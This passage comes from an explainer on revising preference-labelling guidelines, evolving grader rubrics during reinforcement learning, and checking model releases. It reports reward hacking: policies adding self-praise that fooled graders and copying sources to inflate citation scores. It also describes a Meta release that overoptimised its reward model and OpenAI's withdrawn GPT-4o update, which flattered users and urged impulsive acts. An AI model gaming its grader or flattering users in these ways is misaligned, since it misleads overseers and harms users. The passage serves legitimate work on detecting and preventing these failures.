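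Guidelines also tend to grow, because each dispute suggests another rule. Going from twenty rules to sixty raises the number of pairs that could conflict from 190 to 1,770, and annotators have to remember all the rules or look them up. Nobody seems to have measured how long guidelines for preference labelling can get before people stop following them. A team can limit the growth by merging rules that share a reason, moving examples into a searchable appendix, and deleting rules that no longer decide any comparisons because the policy has stopped making the mistakes they address.

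### Issuing a version

When a draft passes its tests, the maintainer gives the guidelines a new version number and records the date, the change, the reason and the disputes that prompted it. Elvira Astoreca (2024), in *Changing Guidelines*, advises publishing changes on a fixed day of the week, so that a label's date shows which version applied. Her advice comes from practice at Argilla, which makes annotation software, not from an experiment. Storing the version number with each label is safer, because some annotators may keep working from an old copy.

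Annotators then need practice with the new rule as well as an announcement. A short exercise could contain five pairs on which the rule changes the answer and five similar pairs on which it doesn't. Annotators who still follow the old guidelines will get the first five wrong, and those who apply the new rule too widely will get the others wrong, so the maintainer can see which mistake to correct.

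### Deciding what to relabel

When the guidelines change, the team still has labels that annotators made under the old version. Elvira Astoreca suggests finding the affected items with filters, keywords and similarity searches, and reviewing those first. If the team can't review everything, it should at least update the test set. It can tolerate some noise in the training data and give recent labels more weight.

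Suppose the team has 200,000 stored pairs. A search for questions about money flags 12,000 as possibly affected by the rule on financial advice. Adjudicators check a random sample of 400 flagged pairs and find that the preferred response changes in 35% of them. That implies about 4,200 outdated labels among the 12,000, with a margin of error of about 560.

The search will have missed some outdated labels. If adjudicators also check 1,000 of the other 188,000 pairs and change 10 labels, that 1% rate implies another 1,880 outdated labels. Because this estimate is based on only 10 cases, the true number could be from about 900 to 3,500.

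| Choice | Labels to buy | Pairs left | Outdated labels left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0 | 200,000 | 6,080 |
| Drop the flagged pairs | 0 | 188,000 | 1,880 |
| Relabel the flagged pairs | 12,000 | 200,000 | 1,880 |
| Relabel everything | 200,000 | 200,000 | 0 |

The last two rows assume that the new labels are all correct. If so, relabelling the flagged pairs takes about 3 labels per correction, while relabelling the rest takes 100. At an invented price of $2 a label, relabelling the flagged pairs would cost $24,000 and relabelling the rest would cost $376,000. The team should relabel the flagged pairs and leave most of the others alone.

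Dropping the flagged pairs costs nothing and leaves the same number of outdated labels, but it discards 7,800 labels that are still valid and most of the reward model's training data about money. It makes sense as a temporary measure if the next training run can't be delayed.

New labels contain mistakes too. If annotators misapply the rule to 10% of the flagged pairs, relabelling replaces 4,200 outdated labels with 1,200 wrong ones, which is still a large improvement. But if only 5% of the flagged labels had been outdated, the same annotators would have made the data worse. As a rough guide, relabelling is worthwhile only when the share of outdated labels is well above the annotators' error rate.

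For the same reason, the audit needs adjudicators who can tell whether a label changed because of the new rule. Ordinary annotators disagree so often that, with only one new label per item, 35% of labels could change even if the rule made almost no difference.

The 1,880 remaining labels are less than 1% of the data, but they all favour the old rule, so they could train the reward model to prefer the wrong answer on a subject that the search missed. The team should read the 10 cases from the audit. If six of them concern insurance, for example, the team can search for insurance pairs and relabel those too.

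### Revision against stability

Every revision creates problems beyond relabelling. Annotators have to unlearn a habit, results from before and after the change become harder to compare, and a reward model may train on labels that follow conflicting rules. Nie and colleagues say their batches were compatible because their guidelines were consistent.

That explanation is plausible, but Meta didn't compare batches with stable guidelines to batches with changing ones. Its instructions also changed, except for two core questions. So the project doesn't show that frequent revision does harm, though it may show that a team can safely change details if it keeps the main standard fixed.

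During its next batch, a team could test whether the old and new versions of its guidelines are compatible. One group of annotators would label a set of pairs using the old version, and another would label the same pairs using the new one. The team would then combine each set of labels with the stored data and train a reward model on each combination. The versions are compatible if the model trained with the new version's labels does better on pairs that the revision covers and no worse on the rest. The team could also use the doubly labelled pairs to link the two versions in later comparisons.

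The team can estimate the cost of delaying a guideline change. In the example, outdated labels make up about 3% of the stock, so a batch of 20,000 similar pairs labeled under the old guidelines would contain about 600 labels that contradict the new rule. The team could correct most of those later for a modest sum, so it can issue ordinary changes together between batches and interrupt a batch only when the old rule rewards dangerous answers or affects a large share of the pairs.

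## Updating the rubrics that automated graders use in training

A language model that grades the policy's responses follows a rubric, much as annotators follow guidelines. A team can revise its guidelines between batches of labels, but the policy may learn to satisfy most of a rubric partway through a single training run. Since 2025, several research groups have developed methods that change the rubric during training.

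### From criteria to a reward

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, trained a model on rubrics that people had written for each prompt. Every criterion has a weight, which is positive if a response should meet the criterion and negative if it shouldn't. The grader reads the prompt, the response and the rubric, and answers yes or no for each criterion. The reward is then

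reward = total weight of the criteria met / total of the positive weights

One of their example prompts asks how to test for carbon dioxide in a reaction. An invented rubric for it, with a grader's verdicts on one response, might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Says to bubble the gas through limewater | +5 | Yes |
| Says that the limewater turns milky | +3 | Yes |
| Explains why it turns milky | +2 | No |
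| Praises its own answer | −4 | Yes |

The reward is (5 + 3 − 4) / 10 = 0.4, and would be 0.8 without the self-praise. The last criterion addresses a problem that Rezaei and colleagues describe from earlier work, in which a policy learned to add remarks such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often fooled the grader.

### When every response earns the same reward

The methods in this section all use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, often eight, and training compares each response's reward with those of the rest of the group:

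advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a rubric has five criteria of equal weight, and all eight responses to a prompt pass the same four and fail the fifth. Every reward is 0.8, so every advantage is zero and the rewards from this prompt don't change the policy. The first four criteria are saturated, and the fifth won't help until some responses pass it.

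Now the team adds a sixth criterion of the same weight, which three of the eight responses pass. Those three get a reward of 5/6, and the other five get 4/6. The advantage is about +1.29 for the three that pass and about −0.77 for the rest, so the policy can learn from this prompt again.

If the responses differ only on the new criterion, their advantages are the same whatever positive weight it has, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. A criterion worth 1 point in 50 then changes the policy as much as one worth 25, so a trivial criterion can dominate training once every response meets the important ones. If the team subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the weight keeps its effect.

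Identical rewards are common. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured them in a model trained like EvoLM, an earlier method that alternates between training the policy and training a rubric writer on a fixed schedule. On 100 fixed prompts, 27% to 32% of groups of responses had identical rewards at the checkpoints up to step 800, and 44% did at step 1,000. Training the rubric writer on a schedule therefore didn't prevent the problem. Identical rewards can also mean that the responses are nearly the same, in which case new criteria won't help.

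### New criteria from pairs of responses

OnlineRubrics, the method of Rezaei and colleagues, adds criteria to the human-written rubric before each policy update:

1. The current policy writes eight responses to the prompt, and a comparison model writes eight more. The comparison model is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step.
2. Another language model, o3-mini, compares the responses in pairs, one from each source. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. Its instructions require it to base each criterion on one of the responses, and to focus on what separates helpful responses from those that game the rubric.
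3. A second prompt removes duplicates and overlapping criteria, which leaves about eight.
4. GPT-4.1-mini grades the responses on the human-written and new criteria together, and the policy trains on the resulting rewards.

In the carbon dioxide example from their paper, the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two responses mention this and get full marks. One also points out that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds a remark about solubility that the user doesn't need. Either difference could become a new criterion.

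Rezaei and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted list of criteria, some of which are missing from the rubric. They prove that the error in the training update is then at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding criteria lowers this limit only if they belong on the true list, and the procedure doesn't check that they do.

They tested the method on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The GPQA column covers a set of difficult science questions, and its results come from separate training runs on expert prompts. The other columns are win rates on open-ended requests.

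| Source of the training reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| One overall score, no rubric | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 | 34.5 |
| Rubrics written by o3-mini | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 36.6 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Human-written rubrics plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
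| Human-written rubrics plus criteria from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the starting model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous policy | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

The comparison with fixed human-written rubrics uses the same prompts, starting model and human-written criteria. The reported gain of up to 8% is the rise on AlpacaEval from 46.4 to 55.0. When scores are adjusted for response length, that version gains only 2.4 points and the other version gains 3.5, so longer responses probably explain much of the rise. The largest gain on GPQA is 1.9 points, or about four of its 198 questions.

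The version with criteria from single responses also uses o3-mini, so it helps isolate the benefit of comparing pairs of responses. That benefit is 6 to 7 points on AlpacaEval. It almost disappears on held-out general prompts with human-written rubrics, where the two versions of OnlineRubrics score 62.7 and 63.2 and the single-response version scores 62.9.

### Evolving rubrics for research reports

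In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long reports with citations. Fixed grading criteria suit this task badly because what a report should contain depends partly on what the searches find.

Before training, GPT-4.1 uses documents from a web search to write initial criteria for each question, which remain in use throughout training. At every training step, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's reports on the question, the searches behind them and the existing criteria. It then adds positive criteria, which reward strengths or relevant facts that the policy has newly found, and negative criteria, which penalise unwanted behaviour such as copying passages word for word from sources to get a better citation score. The summarisation policies of Ziegler and colleagues showed similar copying, which a negative criterion can penalise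 during the run in which it appears.

GPT-4.1-mini gives each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. To keep the list short, the system drops any added criterion on which all the reports score the same. It then keeps only the remaining added criteria whose scores have the highest standard deviations.

This ranking can displace a check for a rare but serious fault in favour of a matter of taste that divides the reports evenly. If half of eight reports pass a criterion, its standard deviation is 0.50, but if only one report fails, it is 0.33. The criterion against copying also drops out once the policy stops copying, so if copying returns, nothing penalises it until GPT-4.1 detects it again.

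Reinforcement learning raised the model's average on four benchmarks from 54.5 to 65.6 (the paper gives 53.9 as the starting average, which doesn't match its four scores). Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model with 30 billion parameters, averaged 50.0, and OpenAI's Deep Research averaged 64.9. These comparisons are between whole systems with different base models and training data, and the open competitors lost points because they didn't produce citations.

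In a controlled comparison, training the same model without evolving rubrics lowered scores by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. Most of the gain over the starting model therefore came from other parts of the training recipe. In shorter runs with fixed rubrics, models trained on criteria based on a web search averaged 56.7, compared with 55.6 for criteria that a model wrote without searching.

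### What triggers a change in newer methods

OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu look for new criteria at every step, even when the old ones still separate the responses. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces a criterion only when all eight responses to a prompt get full marks on it. GPT-5.4 writes up to three replacements based on differences between the responses that the rest of the rubric misses, and the grader scores the same eight responses on them before the policy update. All other criteria keep their wording and scores, including any that every response fails, because those may be requirements that the policy hasn't yet learned to meet.

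In one example, all eight video scripts contain everything the user asked for, so that criterion no longer distinguishes between them. The criterion that replaces it is whether the plot explains its events. One script scores zero because its ghost turns out to be a fear of failure, which leaves the supernatural events unexplained.

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, train the rubric writer alongside the policy at every step. Both are the same base model with different small sets of added weights. The policy writes several answers, the rubric writer produces several rubrics, and a separate model grades every answer under every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score across the rubrics. A rubric's reward has four equal parts:

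- how far it spreads the answers' scores
- how varied its criteria are
- how closely it resembles a rubric prepared in advance
- how much it helps the policy improve its answers, as measured by the prepared rubric.

Chen and colleagues' method, RACE, also trains a rubric writer, but only when it seems necessary. If a group's rewards are nearly identical, the system checks whether the responses are also alike in wording and meaning. It skips the group if they are; otherwise, it treats the rubric as the problem and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as a pair. When enough groups have high, nearly equal rewards, policy training pauses and the rubric writer trains on the saved pairs until its progress levels off.

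| Method | What triggers a change | Who writes the criteria | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | Every step | o3-mini | The human-written criteria |
| DR Tulu | Every step | GPT-4.1 | The criteria from the first web search |
| EvoRubrics | Every step | A rubric writer that trains alongside the policy | The grader and the prepared rubrics |
| RARE | Full marks for every response on a criterion | GPT-5.4 | All other criteria, and each criterion's maximum score |
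| RACE | High, nearly equal rewards on many prompts | The policy's own model, in separate training phases | The grader |

The most careful comparison is in *RARE*. Tian and colleagues gave the fixed and changing rubrics the same starting criteria and training data, and averaged four runs. Scripts scored 71.98 out of 100 with fixed rubrics, 75.80 when replacement criteria targeted flaws, and 73.96 when they described desirable qualities. Criteria that target flaws may have worked better because they leave the policy free to fix those flaws in different ways. An adapted version of DR Tulu's method scored 70.37, so changing a rubric can be worse than leaving it alone. But GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and scored the test scripts, so its biases may have inflated the gain.

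RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks and EvoLM averaged 71.3, with the same starting model, prompts, grader and number of policy updates. Two of the eight benchmarks account for more than half of the gain. When Chen and colleagues kept RACE's sorting of groups but went back to fixed phases, the average was also 71.3, so the timing seems to matter. With RACE, about a quarter of groups still had identical rewards.

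On the hard cases in HealthBench, a medical benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter model earned 36.6% of the available points after training with EvoRubrics and 27.8% with fixed rubrics prepared in advance. An 8-billion-parameter model earned 42.3% and 38.3%, respectively. The runs started from the same checkpoint, but Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once. They also tested OnlineRubrics, with which the smaller model scored 8.0%, down from 22.5% before training, and the larger model scored 37.7%. The smaller model's drop looks more like the result of an unstable run than a fair measure of the method.

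### When the rubric and the policy adapt to each other

With all of these methods, the criteria may gradually stop reflecting what people want. Suppose half of a policy's answers end with a follow-up question. A rubric writer that looks for differences between answers might add a criterion that rewards this. Soon every answer ends with a question, so the criterion no longer separates them and the writer looks for another difference. Each round adds another habit that nobody asked for. Unlike in ordinary overoptimisation, the scoring standard also changes as the policy does.

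RACE seems especially vulnerable to this. It saves pairs of responses because the old rubric scored them almost equally, then rewards a new rubric for widening the gap in the direction of the old ranking. If the old scores were 0.81 and 0.80, a new rubric that scores the same responses 0.90 and 0.80 gets the maximum reward, even if people prefer the second response. If the old scores were exactly equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule decides which response counts as better.

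Ding and colleagues came closest to testing the objection when they trained a version of EvoRubrics without the prepared rubrics, so that its criteria had no outside reference. All rows below are for the 4-billion-parameter model, and the last three start from the model in the second row.

| Training | HealthBench, hard cases | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, first turn | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
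| None | 22.5% | 56.0% | 7.82 | 47.8% |
| Imitating a stronger model's answers | 23.8% | 45.7% | 7.50 | 38.8% |
| Fixed prepared rubrics | 27.8% | 42.2% | 6.04 | 32.5% |
| EvoRubrics with prepared rubrics | 36.6% | 60.5% | 7.74 | 53.9% |
| EvoRubrics without prepared rubrics | 34.0% | 41.7% | 6.55 | 34.5% |

Without the prepared rubrics, the model still improved on HealthBench, which supplied its training questions, but got worse on another medical test, at conversation and at following detailed instructions. Drift would produce this pattern, but so might the narrow training data, since training on fixed rubrics caused similar losses. The table is therefore stronger evidence that an outside reference helps than that mutual adaptation does harm. The same model graded the training answers and the HealthBench and RaR-Medicine tests, so any bias it has affects both training and those test scores.

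The rubric writer improved very little by another measure. In RubricBench, a public test, a grader uses the writer's rubric to pick the better of two responses. Training with EvoRubrics raised the smaller model's accuracy from 48.9% to 51.9%, and guessing would give about 50%. A large rise in the policy's scores therefore doesn't show that the rubrics became much better at identifying good answers.

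An experiment with DR Tulu is more reassuring. Shao and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini as rubric writer and grader with Qwen3-8B, the model the policy had started from. After 1,000 steps, the average score on benchmarks with human-written or human-verified rubrics was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models and 54.5 before reinforcement learning. However, Qwen3-8B stayed fixed in both roles throughout, and only the criteria changed. A longer run, or one that also trained the rubric writer, might give different results.

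Direct checks by people are the best evidence against drift, and *RARE* reports the clearest one. Five doctoral students in computer science compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced each script, and each pair received three ratings. Most raters preferred the script from the model trained with changing rubrics in 38 pairs and the one from the model trained with fixed rubrics in 13, with no clear winner in the other nine. Counting each of those nine as half a win gives a 70.8% preference for changing rubrics, with a 95% interval from 60.0% to 80.8%. The students weren't professional screenwriters, but their ratings make it unlikely that the whole gain came from GPT-5.4's preferences.

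Rezaei and colleagues checked their graders rather than the finished policy. People judged several responses to each of 500 general and 500 expert prompts against the human-written criteria. The graders' average AUC (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) was 0.81 on the general prompts and 0.77 on the expert ones. This check didn't cover the criteria that o3-mini added later. The main evidence for RACE comes from benchmarks in mathematics, code, reasoning and factual knowledge. A lenient grader can't inflate those scores, but they are weak evidence of whether people would prefer the answers.

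### Updating the grader on human critiques

A new rubric changes a grader's instructions but not the grader's model, which can also become less accurate as the policy changes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. Their setting is unusual because the policy being trained is itself a grader, which reads two responses, writes a critique and chooses the better response.

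A grader choosing between only two options can easily pick the right one for the wrong reasons. On preference pairs from HelpSteer3, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with a flawed critique. The researchers therefore gave extra reward for a correct choice if the critique made the same main points as a human critique of the same pair. Only part of the training data had human critiques, so a second model, MetaRM, learned to predict the extra reward for the rest.

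At each training step, MetaRM first learns from the policy's newest critiques of pairs that have human critiques. It then scores the policy's critiques of the other pairs. A version of MetaRM trained only before the run lost accuracy as the policy's critiques changed, but the updated version didn't. With asynchronous scoring, a step for the 7-billion-parameter model took 196 seconds instead of 156. That model averaged 63.4% on seven tests, compared with 61.6% without the extra reward. The paper prints the first average as 64.8%, which doesn't match the seven scores it reports.

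The human critiques stayed useful because they describe fixed pairs of responses. The researchers can compare each new critique the policy writes of a pair with the same human critique, even if the policy phrases it differently. A chat policy, by contrast, keeps writing new responses, so a team that wants to update its grader this way needs new human labels for those responses.

### A gold set and a log of criteria

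A team can use its gold set to test a criterion before adding it to the rubric. Suppose the proposed criterion rewards answers that end with a follow-up question, and in 60 of 400 gold pairs only one of the two responses ends with one. If that response is the settled choice in 27 of the 60 pairs (45%), there is no sign that people want the question, and the team should leave the criterion out. If it is the settled choice in 45 pairs (75%), the rate is above 50% even with a margin of error of about 11 points, so the criterion would be worth a trial.

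Criteria written for a single prompt need a different test. The team regularly has the rubric writer produce rubrics for the gold set's prompts, uses them to grade the gold pairs, and measures how often the higher-scoring response is the one people preferred. If this rate falls while the policy's reward rises, the team should pause training and read the newest criteria. The gold pairs must include recent responses, and the rubric writer must not train on any of the gold pairs.

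Human-written criteria also give some protection, but giving them a large weight doesn't guarantee it. Once all the responses in a group satisfy them, an untested criterion can determine every advantage, however small its weight. The team could skip the policy update for any group whose responses differ only on untested criteria. That would slow training, and nobody seems to have measured by how much.

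A log makes changes to the rubrics visible. For each criterion, it should record the wording and weight, the model that wrote it, the responses that prompted it, the share of responses that met it at first and later, and the reason for any removal. OnlineRubrics produces about eight criteria per prompt, so one pass through its 3,364 training prompts yields roughly 27,000, too many for anyone to read in full. Rezaei and colleagues used a language model to group the new criteria by theme and found that many concerned evidence, practicality and structure. A reviewer could read a sample from each large group and all the criteria that failed the gold-set test.

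A team can also use the log to check whether old problems have returned, by grading a sample of current responses on the removed criteria every few hundred steps. Tian and colleagues ran a similar check and found that their policies still met most of the earlier requirements. Grading 200 responses on 50 removed criteria takes 10,000 verdicts, which is far less trouble than discovering after the run that the policy has gone back to copying its sources.

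### Comparing scores from different rubric versions

Changing the rubric changes the scores even if the policy stays the same. When *RARE* replaced criteria, scripts that had just earned full marks on the old ones averaged 82% on the new ones. This doesn't affect GRPO, which compares responses only within a group scored under one rubric. But it can make a chart of average reward over time misleading. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher training reward didn't always come with better benchmark results.

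Suppose a team's rubric has five criteria of equal weight in June, and the policy scores 0.80. In July the team adds a sixth, and the new policy scores 0.77. To find out whether the policy has got worse, the team grades the stored June responses under the new version and the July responses under the old one, with the same prompts and the same grader:

| Policy | Version 1, five criteria | Version 2, six criteria |
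|---|---|---|
| June | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| July | 0.82 | 0.77 |

The July policy is better under both versions of the rubric. The score fell from 0.80 to 0.77 only because of the hard sixth criterion, which 20% of the June responses and 50% of the July responses passed.

Rescoring requires few new verdicts if the grader judges each criterion separately and hasn't changed. For the 500 stored June responses, the team needs only 500 new verdicts, all on the sixth criterion. If the team has also replaced the grader or altered its prompt, it needs all 3,000, six per response. A grader that reads the whole rubric and returns one score, as in RACE, has to grade every response again whenever a criterion changes.

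The improvement is 0.02 under version 1 and 0.07 under version 2. If the sixth criterion came from comparing the July policy with an older one, it may reward something that the July policy already did more often, whether or not people care about it. The team should therefore report both improvements and use human preferences on a sample of June and July responses to decide whether the larger improvement is real.

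## Checking whether a round has worked

A round ends with a candidate policy that scores higher than the current policy on the round's reward model. This is weak evidence that the candidate is better, because training directly optimized that score. The team therefore also compares the two policies in other ways before release, though each comparison can miss something.

| Check | What the team measures | What it can miss |
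|---|---|---|
| Reward-model win rate | How often the reward model scores the candidate's response above the current policy's | Errors that the policy has learned to exploit |
| Blind human comparison | How often annotators prefer the candidate's response without knowing which policy wrote it | Habits that show only across many conversations, and mistakes that annotators can't detect |
| Anchor items | Whether graders and annotators still judge old items as they did before | Anything new in the candidate's responses |
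| Style measures | Length, emojis, lists and stock phrases | Habits that nobody thought to count |
| Limited live trial | What a small random group of users does | Slow effects, and harm that users don't notice |

Anchor items test the judges and not the candidate, so it makes sense to look at them first.

For the human comparison, Nie and colleagues had annotators chat with two versions of the model at once and choose the better response at every turn. One of the two responses, picked at random, stayed in the conversation. If the preferred response always stayed, the better version would write most of the history, and the other version would end up continuing in the better version's style.

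Differences between successive versions are often small. Before the public launch of Meta's chat characters, annotators preferred each new version to the previous one only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time. Distinguishing 52.5% from an even split takes about 3,140 comparisons at the usual 80% power (7.85 × 0.25 / 0.025²). Comparing every version with the same outside model makes slow progress easier to see. The characters' win rate against GPT-4o rose from 37.4% for version 3 to 46.2% for version 7.

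The team also ran public benchmarks to make sure that improving conversation didn't make the model too much worse at other tasks. They found some loss in math, with Version 7 scoring 50.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model of the same size.

### Reading a reward-model win rate

A reward model that makes random errors pulls the win rate towards 50%. If annotators prefer the candidate on a share h of prompts, and the reward model agrees with them with probability a, then

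win rate = h × a + (1 − h) × (1 − a)

Meta's November reward model was right on 72.5% of its latest static batch. At that accuracy, a candidate that annotators prefer on 60% of prompts would have a win rate of only 54.5% under the reward model, and one they prefer on every prompt would reach 72.5%. A win rate of 70% would therefore mean that annotators prefer the candidate on about 94% of prompts, which is implausible for a routine update. The reward model's errors are much more likely to be favouring the candidate, as a result of overoptimisation.

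Even Meta's early versions show signs of this. The reward model scored each new version higher 53.6% to 57.6% of the time, always more often than annotators preferred it. If the reward model's errors had been random, its win rates would have been closer to 50% than the annotators' were. Some of the gap may instead come from annotators judging live conversations while the reward model scored responses to fixed prompts.

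Anthropic measured a similar mismatch in 2022. Crowdworkers compared snapshots of a policy from different points in training, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A one-point difference in reward-model score corresponds to 174 Elo points, or a 73% win rate. The scores predicted much larger Elo gains than the crowdworkers' choices showed. For example, if the scores imply a 73% win rate but people choose the newer snapshot 60% of the time, the real gain is about 70 Elo points instead of 174.

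Much of that mismatch came from a difference in the conversations. During training, the policy wrote only the last response in a conversation that other models had written, but in the test the two snapshots wrote every response. The researchers found this by scoring the crowdworkers' conversations with the reward model, and any team can do the same with the transcripts of its human comparison. If the scores match people's preferences there, the training prompts are probably unrepresentative. If the reward model still overrates the candidate, the reward model needs new labels.

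### CharacterFlywheel's version 12

The best-documented failed round produced version 12 of Meta's chat characters, released on 25 November 2024. On user traffic, the reward model scored its responses above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, the highest rate in the project. On internal traffic, the rate was 43.7%. In the live trial, engagement breadth rose by 0.05% and engagement depth fell by 2.9%.

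Meta's trials typically send 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the current one. The table shows all eight versions since the public launch.

| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
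| **12** | **70.7%** | **43.7%** | **+0.05%** | **−2.9%** |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy towards responses that the reward model couldn't judge reliably. They capped the win rate at 65%, with a target of 60%, and began to treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning. They also revised the guidelines and the training data to curb emojis.

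The paper's results support the second warning better than the first. Versions 11 and 14 also exceeded 65% on user traffic, yet they were among the three most successful releases. The paper describes versions 13 to 15 as staying within the ceiling, although version 14 reached 68.1%, and elsewhere gives the limit as 70%. By contrast, the gap between the two win rates was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. Because there was only one failure, neither threshold is well established.

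The failure was fairly small. The 95% interval for the change in depth runs from −5.6% to −0.2%, so the loss is only just distinguishable from zero. Depth counts only people who engaged, so it can also fall when a release attracts casual users. If 50 people send 20 messages each and a new version brings in five more people who send 5 messages each, the average drops from 20 to 18.6 even though nobody has written less. Breadth hardly moved in version 12, so new casual users probably explain little of its drop in depth.

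The paper is inconsistent about what the two win rates compare. In the text, they measure the new version on two sets of conversations, one from the public and one from Meta's staff and vendors, but in a figure caption they come from two reward models, one trained on each kind of traffic. A team that wants to copy the check has to choose between these designs. With one reward model and two sets of prompts, a gap between the win rates may mean that the candidate really is better for one group and worse for the other, and only a human comparison on both sets can establish whether it is. With two reward models, a gap means that they rank the versions differently, and new labels on the responses they rank differently would show which model to trust.

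Checking with a second type of reward model provided little warning. Version 12's win rate was 66.8% under the pairwise model, not far below the 70.7% under the pointwise model. Both reward models were trained on the same preference data, so they probably shared many errors.

The 65% ceiling also depends on the accuracy of Meta's reward model. If the reward model is right 72.5% of the time, a 65% win rate implies that annotators prefer the candidate on 83% of prompts. If it is right 85% of the time, the same win rate implies 71%, which is less suspicious. A team can use the formula to set its own ceiling.

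All of this concerns engagement. A week of data can show that people came back more often, but not whether they benefited.

### Counting stylistic habits

Counting simple features of responses is an easy way to catch habits that annotators miss when they compare two responses at a time. These features can be as simple as the number of emojis in a response or whether it contains the words "I feel like".

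Nie and colleagues apply these measures at three points. In the preference data, they compare chosen with rejected responses. If 40% of the chosen responses contained an emoji and only 25% of the rejected ones did, the reward model would probably learn to reward emojis. They also compare the responses that the reward model accepts for training with those it rejects. Finally, they measure the policy's output after each stage of training to see which stage introduced a habit.

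The counts revealed several overused phrases, including "OMG" in 4.14% of responses, "LOL" in 3.3% and "mind blown" in 3.2%. The team wrote a program to remove such phrases from the training examples and prompts, and reported 60% fewer repetitive phrases in live traffic. People can only measure habits they have thought to look for, so reading a sample of replies is also worthwhile. Someone who reads 100 replies will see "mind blown" about three times, which may or may not be enough to notice it.

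The paper's text reports a spike in emojis in versions 11 and 12, but in its table of results the share of responses with an emoji falls from 20.2% for version 10 to 15.9% for version 11 and 16.7% for version 12. The table has no figures for later versions. The spike may have appeared on a different set of prompts, or in the number of emojis per response, which can double while the share of responses that contain one stays the same. Teams should record both the share and the number per response, on a set of prompts that doesn't change between versions.

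### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

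OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

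An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward takes 0.30 points off a flattering reply, and three new changes each add 0.12. With any one change, a flattering reply still loses 0.18 points, but with all three it gains 0.06, so training makes flattery more common. OpenAI has not published a test with the ratings removed, so we have only its judgement of how much they contributed.

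Most of the checks had gone well:

- **Offline tests** of ability and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- **The live trial** suggested that the small group of users who tried the update liked it.
- **Expert testers**, who talk to every candidate before release, were less happy. Some felt that it was "slightly off", and several worried about its tone and style.

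Despite the testers' unfavorable impressions, OpenAI chose to release an update that had good numbers. It later called this the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a somewhat different account, based on interviews with current and former employees. Four employees said that users in the trial had preferred the candidate's responses and had been more likely to come back daily. Three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the release. OpenAI had written that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but if the employees are right, the testers had already named the problem.

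The same reporters found that the restored version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept the March version because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Rolling back helps only to the extent that the older version lacks the fault, so a team should run any new test on that version too.

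OpenAI promised to let problems with behaviour, such as sycophancy or deception, block a release even when the live trial looks good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy to the release process, give testers' impressions more weight, and let users who volunteer try some updates first. When it uses feedback, it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Both posts date from the days after the failure, so they show what OpenAI intended but not how well the changes worked.

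### What user ratings reward

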